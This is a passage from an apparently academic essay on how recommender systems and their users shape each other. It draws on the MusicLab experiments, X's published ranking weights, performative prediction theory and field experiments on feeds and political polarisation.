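A fifth of the participants were randomly assigned to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into eight separate "worlds", each with a tenth of the participants. People in a world could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. Each experiment had about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent condition.

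In the first experiment, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid, randomly ordered for each person. In the second, 7,192 people saw them in a single column. People in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded song at the top, while those in the independent condition saw a random order and no download counts.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its share of all downloads. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap in share between two randomly chosen songs, scaled to run from 0 (all songs do equally well) to 1 (complete inequality). To measure unpredictability, they calculated the absolute difference in each song's share between every pair of worlds and averaged these differences. A song with 10 per cent of downloads in one world and 2 per cent in another contributes eight percentage points for that pair. They then averaged the results over all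 48 songs. To compare the independent group fairly, they split it into random halves 1,000 times.

In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent condition, with popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. Success was also less predictable, in that the same song's share differed more between worlds than between halves of the independent group. These differences were significant at the 1 per cent level in the first experiment and the 0.1 per cent level in the second. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment, which ranked the songs by popularity.

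Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition, and better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

This is good evidence for the weaker claim about coupling. The eight worlds used the same software and the same songs, and the researchers assigned listeners to them at random, so neither the software nor the listeners' prior tastes can explain why different songs won in different worlds. Wimsatt's first test supports the same conclusion. In the independent condition, admitting listeners in a different order would not have changed any song's total, because nobody knew what anyone else had chosen. In the eight worlds, a different order could have produced different hits. But the results do not support strong emergence, because people responding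 to a running count are enough to explain them.

The comparison between the two experiments is less secure than the comparisons within each one. Women and girls made up 36 per cent of participants in the first and 74 per cent in the second, although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had much effect. In the second experiment, a popular song had both a high count and a place at the top of the page, so the results can't separate following the crowd from clicking on whatever comes first. At least half of the people in each experiment listened to no more than one song and downloaded nothing. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it.

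Later experiments support the main result. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar patterns among participants with rather different backgrounds, behaviour and tastes. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment with 12,207 participants, some of whom saw inverted popularity figures that made unpopular songs look popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though this did not hold for the market as a whole. Even false counts therefore influenced people's choices.

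### Intended functions and emergent ones

Leslie and colleagues call recommenders socio-technical partly because operators intend them to change behaviour, for instance to get people to stay longer or buy more. This reason concerns a recommender's purpose, whereas emergence concerns how people and software together produce an effect. An effect can be either intended or emergent without being both.

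Whether an operator intends a function is separate from whether the function is emergent. An operator intends its servers to store videos, and they do so without any help from viewers. It may also intend its recommendations to lengthen visits and find that they don't, in which case they lack that function in Cummins's sense. In the music market, nobody chose which songs would become hits in each world. The researchers expected social influence to make a difference, but the particular hits came from listeners' choices and the display of earlier ones. Longer viewing on a successful video site is both intended and emergent, which may be why the two ideas are easily confused.

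Intention is an unreliable test for coupling. A hobbyist who sorts a list of songs by downloads, without wanting to influence anybody, has built much the same thing as the second music experiment. If intention were the test, this list would not count as socio-technical, but a failed attempt to keep people on a website would.

Elsewhere in the same glossary entry, Leslie and colleagues avoid the problem by saying that the socio-technical perspective considers the goals a technology "is meant to, or does, achieve", which covers actual effects as well as intended ones. Their other reason for calling the video site socio-technical is that it depends on knowledge about viewers, which is a fact about how the system works, whatever its operator wants. It seems best to judge whether a system is coupled by what it does, and to consider the operator's intentions separately.

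Intentions can also change after a system is running. Suppose a company discovers that its ranking keeps people watching late at night, and retains the ranking for that reason. The ranking contributes to the company's revenue as it did before, so its function in Cummins's sense has not changed. But the company can no longer call the effect an accident, because the effect now helps explain why the ranking is still there. This makes it a function in the etiological sense too.

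## How recommender systems and their users shape each other

The website in the music experiments only counted downloads and, in one version, sorted songs by the count. Large platforms train a model on people's responses, use it to decide what those people see next, and train it again on what they did. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) use the title term for a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. They accept that librarians, friends and television advertisers have always influenced choices, but argue that recommenders are different because they are on every platform, fit their suggestions closely to the person, and record both the suggestion and the response. Platforms can also retrain them quickly, with little human oversight.

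### One cycle of X's feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking code than most platforms. The first release came in 2023. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the weights it uses in production and the code that trains its model in August 2026.

A cycle begins when a person opens the "For You" feed and X's servers gather a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows. A model finds the others by turning the person's profile and past activity into a list of numbers, doing the same for each post, and picking the posts whose numbers most closely match the person's. X (2026) describes this step in the notes to its May release. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen, and posts from accounts they have blocked.

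Next, a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, predicts how this person would respond to each post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions per post, including the chances of a like, a reply, a repost or a complaint, and how many seconds the person will look at it. The model's predictions for one post don't depend on which other posts are competing with it.

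The software then combines the predictions into one score, S = Σ wₖpₖ. Here pₖ is the predicted probability of response k, wₖ is the weight X gives to that response, and Σ means that the products are added up. These are some of the weights that Antipov lists:

| Predicted response | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
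| Click "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Suppose a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking one post, a 2 per cent chance of replying to it and a 0.1 per cent chance of clicking "not interested". Ignoring other responses, the first post scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.043, or about 0.107. A second post has a 20 per cent chance of a like, a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.2 per cent chance of "not interested". It scores about 0.039 and ranks lower, although the viewer is twice as likely to like it.

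The weights in X's code multiply the chance that a particular viewer will respond to a post in a given way, not the number of people who already have. After the August release, some readers of the code mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, by dividing the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. X added a note to the code explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

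In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which reflect the company's judgement of what each response is worth. They note that X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 in the 2023 formula to 5 in August 2026. In Ropohl's terms, X builds its own goals into the product through these weights.

The software then cuts a second post by the same author to 62.5 per cent of its score, and a third to about 44 per cent. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75 per cent, and another step spaces out posts that are too similar. According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), platforms usually want this variety because it helps long-term engagement. The software selects 50 posts, removes any that break visibility rules, and shows about 35.

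X records what the viewer does with the recommended posts. Recent activity is part of the input the next time the viewer asks for a feed, so the recommendations can change while the model stays the same. X can also retrain the model on the accumulated records, which changes its predictions for everyone. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain their models.

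Rules as well as behaviour determine what goes into the record. According to Antipov, a negative response affects ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed. If members of a group chat open a post from a link and report it together, their reports should therefore have less effect on its ranking.

Outsiders can follow these steps in the code but cannot reproduce the results. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The August 2026 release filled in some important settings, but it supplies synthetic data for experiments instead of real users' histories. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the newer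 code less transparent than it might seem because a transformer now selects the posts.

### How creators respond

People who write posts also adapt to the ranking. In January 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) advised creators on X to leave hooks that make people want to reply and to be "slightly contrarian". Four days after the August weights appeared, Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passed on advice for working within them, and Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, soon did the same for musicians. If creators follow such advice, more of the next day's candidate posts will be written to attract replies, and the model will train on the replies they get.

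This forms a second feedback loop, in which the ranking changes what people make and therefore what there is to rank. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) calls this an adversarial feedback loop. In one of its examples, a hospital offers extra follow-up care to patients whom a model rates as high-risk, and a patient who knows this might exaggerate her symptoms.

After the 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that people could use the published formula to game the ranking. X has since taken steps against this. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that push people to reply, share or click. A release in early December made the software check the top 200 candidates for these labels. X says that predicted replies do not count towards the score of a post with the reply label.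 Mick could not confirm that this penalty was active, because one switch is missing from the public code.

The advice and the labels don't show how many creators changed what they posted, but X would have had little reason to write rules against posting just to get replies if nobody did it. X responded to creators with a new rule as well as retraining, so its staff are part of the feedback loop too.

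### When the data depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models these loops mathematically. Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, meaning that the model in use does not affect how likely each kind of example is. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

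Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. For a recommender, it describes how people respond when the model chooses what they see. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about an example Z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ).

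Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data for judging them. Companies often deal with changing data by repeated retraining. They collect data while the current model θₜ is in use and then choose the next model to fit those data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θₜ).

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it produces. An optimal point is a model with the lowest possible performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data it would itself produce. A company may reach a stable point by retraining alone, but to find an optimal point it has to know how people would respond to models it has never used.

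The two can differ even in a simple case. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin, but the same numbers apply to a video site where half the videos are about cooking and half about football. The model predicts that a viewer will finish a cooking video with probability 0.5 + θ and a football video with probability 0.5 − θ. The true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ, because the viewer's tastes shift slightly towards whatever the model favours.

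If θ starts at 0, the completion rates in the data are 0.7 for cookery and 0.3 for football, so retraining sets θ to 0.2. That raises the true rate for cookery to 0.74, and the next θ is 0.24. The one after is 0.248, and the values approach a stable point at 0.25. There the model predicts 0.75 for cookery and 0.25 for football, and both predictions are exactly right.

The optimal point is at θ = 1/3, where the model predicts about 0.83 for cookery but the true rate is about 0.77. Its average squared error is still lower than at the stable point (0.183 compared with 0.188), because the exaggerated prediction makes the viewer's behaviour more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. The point is optimal only in that it minimises the loss, and a viewer might not welcome this way of reducing it.

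Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The number ε limits how far the data can shift, in earth mover's distance, when the parameters change by one unit. This distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth. The number γ is a minimum for how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

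The condition roughly means that people must not react too strongly when the model changes. Suppose a navigation service predicts whether a road will be jammed, and every driver avoids the road if the service predicts a jam and takes it otherwise. Each forecast produces the opposite outcome, so each retrained model reverses the one before, and retraining never settles.

The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex, meaning it forms a single bowl when plotted against the parameters. Neural networks like X's don't generally meet this requirement. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore restates the problem in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest reaches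 a stable point in a broader class of problems.

Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, stable and optimal points lie close together if the data respond only weakly to the model. When the data respond more strongly, the points can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining converges to the point with the highest performative risk. Even a model with low performative risk may not satisfy viewers, because the risk measures only how accurate its predictions are.

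The framework also covers creators. In a simulation of credit scoring, Perdomo and colleagues assume that loan applicants change the information a bank sees about them for as long as the benefit outweighs the effort. Under their assumptions, applicants change a feature more if the model gives it more weight or if it is easier to change. By the same reasoning, a large weight on replies would encourage creators to seek them, especially since adding a provocative question to a post takes almost no effort.

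### Two equally popular items

A feedback loop can mislead a platform even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose people like items A and B equally and click each of them half the times they see it. By chance, A starts with 6 past clicks and B with 4. The software ranks items by total clicks and gives the leader all of the next 100 showings. On average, A gets 50 more clicks, bringing the totals to 56 and 4. A's share of all clicks rises from 60 to about 93 per cent, and B can never catch up because nobody sees it.

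Random display would change this. The table assumes that the leader stays the same for all 100 showings and that the random showings divide evenly.

| Rule for the next 100 showings | Showings of A and B | Expected new clicks | Expected totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All go to the leader | 100 and 0 | 50 and 0 | 56 and 4 |
| 80 go to the leader, 20 are random | 90 and 10 | 45 and 5 | 51 and 9 |
| All are random | 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 31 and 29 |

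With 20 random showings, the gap between the totals still grows from 2 clicks to 42, but the platform now has some evidence about B. An engineer who divides new clicks by showings would expect the same rate for A (45 out of 90) and B (5 out of 10). Random display therefore helps only if the platform also stops ranking by raw totals.

Ten showings are not much evidence, though. In about one case in nine, B would get fewer than three clicks or more than seven, and look much worse or better than it is. Random display also loses clicks when the items are not equally good. If people clicked B only 30 per cent of the time, showing it ten times in place of A would get the platform two fewer clicks on average.

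X's ranking uses predicted probabilities, so it can't get stuck in quite this way. But its model still has little data to predict from when few people have seen a post. According to JOPR, the August code can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place in the feed. The code also had an option to choose this post partly at random, but it was switched off.

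### Learning a preference, changing it, or changing the record

People might seem to strongly prefer A if you saw only the totals of 56 and 4. Three different processes can shift what people click, and they are easiest to tell apart by how likely a person is to click an item if she sees it.

Three different things could be happening with Ana, the chess viewer who was offered a video about repairing clocks. She may have liked clocks all along, in which case her chance of clicking is the same as before and the software has learned her preference by improving its estimate of that chance. She may have had no interest in clocks until the recommendations gave her one, in which case they have changed her preference and her chance of clicking has risen. Or the site may now show her many more clock videos, which she clicks at the same rate as before, so that her history fills up with clocks although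 neither her taste nor the software's estimate of it has changed.

Fybish and Susnjak describe two kinds of data shift that roughly match the last two cases. In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the relation between their features and the outcomes stays the same, as when a hospital's triage system alters which patients arrive. In a concept shift, that relation changes. Performative prediction covers both, since D(θ) may change because people have changed or because they have seen different things. A proof that retraining converges does not show which of these happened.

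Ordinary logs can't show whether recommendations change users' tastes either, because they record responses only to the items the software selected. A platform would have to show some items at random before and after a period of recommendations, then compare the click rates. It would also need a similar group of people who had not received the recommendations, since tastes also change for other reasons. Field experiments can provide such a group.

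Another test is whether the change lasts once the system is gone. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people steered robotic vehicles remotely with automated help. The researchers kept observing the pairs after switching the help off, and found effects on how people gave way to each other that immediate performance would not have revealed. Even a lasting change in clicks might be a change in habit rather than preference, so it would help to ask people what they want as well.

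### What simulations have found

Researchers first studied many of these effects in simulations, where they could observe every choice and set every preference. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulated recommenders that learn from people who have already received recommendations. The users' behaviour became more alike, but the items did not suit them any better. This finding is about behaviour, and people who see the same items may choose the same ones without their tastes becoming more similar.

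Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences could change. They argue that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to move people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. This resembles the video example, where exaggeration reduced the error by making the viewer more predictable. They propose using a model trained on past interactions to estimate these shifts before deploying a recommender, and penalising any that go beyond a range considered safe. In the simulations, penalised recommenders avoided manipulating users and still produced engagement. Somebody still has to decide which shifts are safe, and one option is to accept those that would have happened without the recommender.

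Pedreschi and colleagues also discuss a theoretical study by Jiang and colleagues, in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly caused users' interests to degenerate. Some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the degeneration. In that model, more accurate predictions alone would not prevent the problem.

More recently, Li and Gao used X's code to rebuild its 2023 ranking in a simulation, which they calibrated with posts about the 2024 American election. They rated each post by the credibility of the websites it linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of the engagement for low-credibility posts and 46 per cent for high-credibility ones. Because X adds together its weighted predictions of engagement, many expected likes can make up for a lack of expected replies. Li and Gao argue that this gives low-credibility posts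 more exposure than they would get if replies were required.

Changing the weights did little to reduce this advantage in the simulation, and sometimes increased it. A threshold that lowered a post's score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better. It reduced the exposure of low-credibility posts without reducing overall engagement, and this result held in 46 robustness checks. Li and Gao treat replies and quotes as signs of more thoughtful engagement, but a reply can be a hasty insult, and a threshold based on replies would give creators another reason to solicit them. X's new labels suggest that this is a problem in practice.

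This extends the earlier simulations by testing one component of a ranking that millions of people used, but it concerns how posts spread and does not establish whether recommendations change what people like. Pedreschi and colleagues say that data on users' choices typically leave out the recommendations that came before them, so researchers have used such data only to validate theoretical models of the loop. To study the loop itself, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, with a record of what the platform recommended, how each person responded, and how the platform then retrained the model.

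## What experiments show about recommenders' effects on people

Simulations can show only how a feedback loop might change people. Field experiments can come closer to showing whether a real feed has done so. Researchers give a randomly chosen group of users a different feed, leave other users' feeds alone, and compare the two groups weeks or months later.

Most of the large experiments took place in the United States and were about politics. They usually measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the opposing one. Researchers often use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

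### The 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who had agreed to take part. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. The experiment ran from late September to late December.

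People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active there. They spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). On Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of the feed, but posts from the opposing side also fell, from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarisation, disagreement over issues or political knowledge.

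Other experiments in the same project had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut people's exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and detected no change in any of the eight attitude measures they had chosen in advance. Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023) describes another experiment, which removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users. Iyer reports that the share of untrustworthy news sources fell from 6.2 to 2.5 per cent, and that polarisation again did not differ significantly.

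### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Meta changed its ranked feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the feed they used as their control.

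Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of more than a thousand news sources across Facebook before and after the election. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may account for much of this difference.

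For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. Reversing a 24 per cent drop would raise this to about 78, so the emergency changes would explain a little under half of the gap, and the ranked feed would still have fewer untrustworthy items. This is only a rough guide, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the changes covered only part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

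Who knew about the changes is also disputed. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

The criticism most directly affects the finding about untrustworthy content. The experiment still found no detectable effect on attitudes, but it compared a chronological feed with one that Meta had partly cleaned up for the election, so it can't show how a chronological feed would compare with Meta's ordinary ranking.

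### What Twitter's ranking selected

A chronological feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, so comparing it with a ranked feed shows what the ranking adds to the user's own choices. Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

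The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and a shift of 0.5 moves them to about the 69th.

| Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
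| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own tests that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. So for political tweets, the ranking increased engagement by choosing posts that people said they wanted less than the ones in their chronological feeds.

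Milli and colleagues also built each person a feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want might therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it less one-sided.

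This study audited what the ranking selected at one point in time. It recorded people's reactions to individual tweets, so it can't show whether those reactions last. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Changing how much hostility people see

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether a week with less hostile content changes how people feel about the opposing party. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 1,256 X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which looked for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. A political post counted as hostile if it expressed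 at least four of them.

After three days of ordinary use, the researchers changed some of the feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which cut exposure by 91 per cent compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, they added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did. Those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first result is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost nothing or about twice the estimate. The similar size of the two effects is a little odd, since one intervention changed exposure far more than the other, but with intervals this wide it may be chance.

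People also reported feeling about five points less angry, on a 100-point scale, while scrolling through a feed with fewer hostile posts, but this effect was not detectable in the survey after the experiment. Neither intervention had a significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), found no detectable difference between the parties.

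Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used either the platforms' ordinary rankings or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. Another two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to interest both sides. The last added news from 95 credible sources.

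Taken together, the five rankings reduced the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The wider polarisation index, which also included questions about friendships across party lines, fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. The 1.5 degrees combines warmer feelings towards the other party with cooler feelings towards participants' own, so it is not directly comparable with Piccardi and colleagues' result, which covers only feelings about the other party.

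The alternative rankings did not detectably change empathy, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so most participants probably still saw ordinary feeds on their phones.

A polarisation result that is significant at the 5 per cent level is not strong evidence by itself when an experiment has ten main outcomes. This result is more believable because the estimates for all five rankings point in the same direction, although only two are individually significant.

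### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi's and Stray's teams tested rankings they had designed themselves. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking X was using in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and 76 per cent of participants were already using the ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Because participants had started on different feeds, the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

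Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed used X more and became more conservative on current issues. Their views on policy and political news moved by 0.12 standard deviations on an index. About 25 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. Of those who switched, 41 per cent had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent of those who did not.

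Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this. Among the 3,759 people who started with the ranked feed, no estimated effect on political attitudes was larger than 0.04 standard deviations or statistically significant. A shortage of participants can't explain the difference, because this group was three times as large as the other. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation.

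Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow may explain the asymmetry. The ranked feed contained more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still have seen in a chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was nine percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts as before.

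If this is right, part of the lasting effect is in the user's list of followed accounts, not only in the user's mind. The ranking showed people certain accounts, they followed them, and X's software used those follows to fill their later feeds. This is the clearest field evidence so far of people and a recommender producing an effect together. But the researchers did not randomly assign which accounts people followed, so the experiment doesn't prove that the new accounts changed anyone's opinions.

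People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, better educated and more likely to use X for news at the start than the other group. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might have affected both people's choice of feed and their response to a new one. The effects seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, and may be specific to X in 2023.

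### Experiments on YouTube-style recommendations

Many people have worried that YouTube leads viewers step by step to extreme videos. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that short-term exposure to recommendations designed to resemble a filter bubble, in which viewers mostly see one side of an issue, had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues class this work with lab studies on simulated platforms and caution that such results may not apply to ordinary use.

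Other research also suggests that recommendations play a smaller role than critics feared. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. The X experiment complicates this argument, because if a ranking influences which accounts people follow, earlier recommendations may have led to some of those subscriptions.

### Why the results differ

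The experiments compared different feeds, so their results conflict less than they might seem to.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of change | Party feelings | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | No detectable effect | Much less time on the platforms |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | No detectable change in engagement |
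| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller | More time on X, less on Facebook and Reddit |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | Views on issues 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | No detectable change in views on issues |

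A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps hostile posts from the people one follows. Piccardi and colleagues removed most of the hostile posts. Seeing less hostility could therefore improve feelings towards the other party even if a chronological feed doesn't.

The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. A new feed can change behaviour on a platform quite easily, because people can only click on or follow what they see. Opinions about current events changed in the X experiment, but party loyalties did not. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to change. Another reason for small effects, according to Nyhan and colleagues, is that little of what people see on Facebook is explicitly about politics or news.

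The feed people used before an experiment also affects what it can detect. Like the X users who switched the algorithm off, participants in the 2020 study were leaving a ranked feed, which they had presumably used for years. Neither group's political attitudes changed detectably. An experiment that only removes the algorithm could miss an effect that occurred when people first started using it.

None of these experiments lasted longer than six months, so they can't measure the effect of years of exposure. Stray and colleagues found no larger shift in party feelings in their six-month trial than Piccardi and colleagues found after one week, which suggests that small influences don't necessarily add up over time. Stray's team also cites industry experience that people generally adjust to a new ranking over about three months, so a longer trial might not have found much more.

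The comparison is loose because the two teams changed feeds and measured party feelings in different ways. A feed can also lead people to follow new accounts, which then supply more of the same material. Still, the result is a reason not to estimate a decade's effect by multiplying a small weekly effect by the number of weeks.

### When everyone's feed changes

All the randomised feed experiments described here changed the feeds of a small fraction of a platform's users, so people were still writing posts for an audience whose feeds had not changed. Iyer notes this problem with the 2020 study, in which people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds Facebook was ranking.

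A little notation makes the gap clear. Let Y(a, b) be the average outcome for people who have feed a while everyone else has feed b. Call the old feed O and the new one N. An experiment on a few individuals measures

Y(N, O) − Y(O, O).

A company or regulator that is considering a change for everyone needs to know

Y(N, N) − Y(O, O) = [Y(N, O) − Y(O, O)] + [Y(N, N) − Y(N, O)].

The last bracket is the additional effect on someone with the new feed when everyone else gets it too. A small trial contains no information about this effect, and recruiting more people only makes the estimate of the first bracket more precise. If a trial gives half of all users the new feed and writers respond by changing their posts, both halves will see the changed posts, so comparing the two halves will still miss much of the effect.

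Suppose that 30 per cent of the posts from accounts Ana follows are hostile, and a ranked feed raises this to 36 per cent of what she sees. If she alone switches to a chronological feed, the figure falls by six percentage points. But writers may have been posting hostile material because the ranking showed it to more people. If everyone switches and writers gradually reduce hostile material to 20 per cent of their posts, the figure falls by 16 points. An experiment that switched only individual users would have found less than half of the effect of switching everyone.

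Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopts them for everyone, partly because less polarised users share less polarising posts, and partly because creators would have a reason to write constructively. But creators might instead learn to add a few compassionate phrases to the same attacks. Creators on X already adapt their posts to its ranking, so a small trial is a poor guide to how a new ranking would work once creators knew about it.

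### Designs that could measure wider effects

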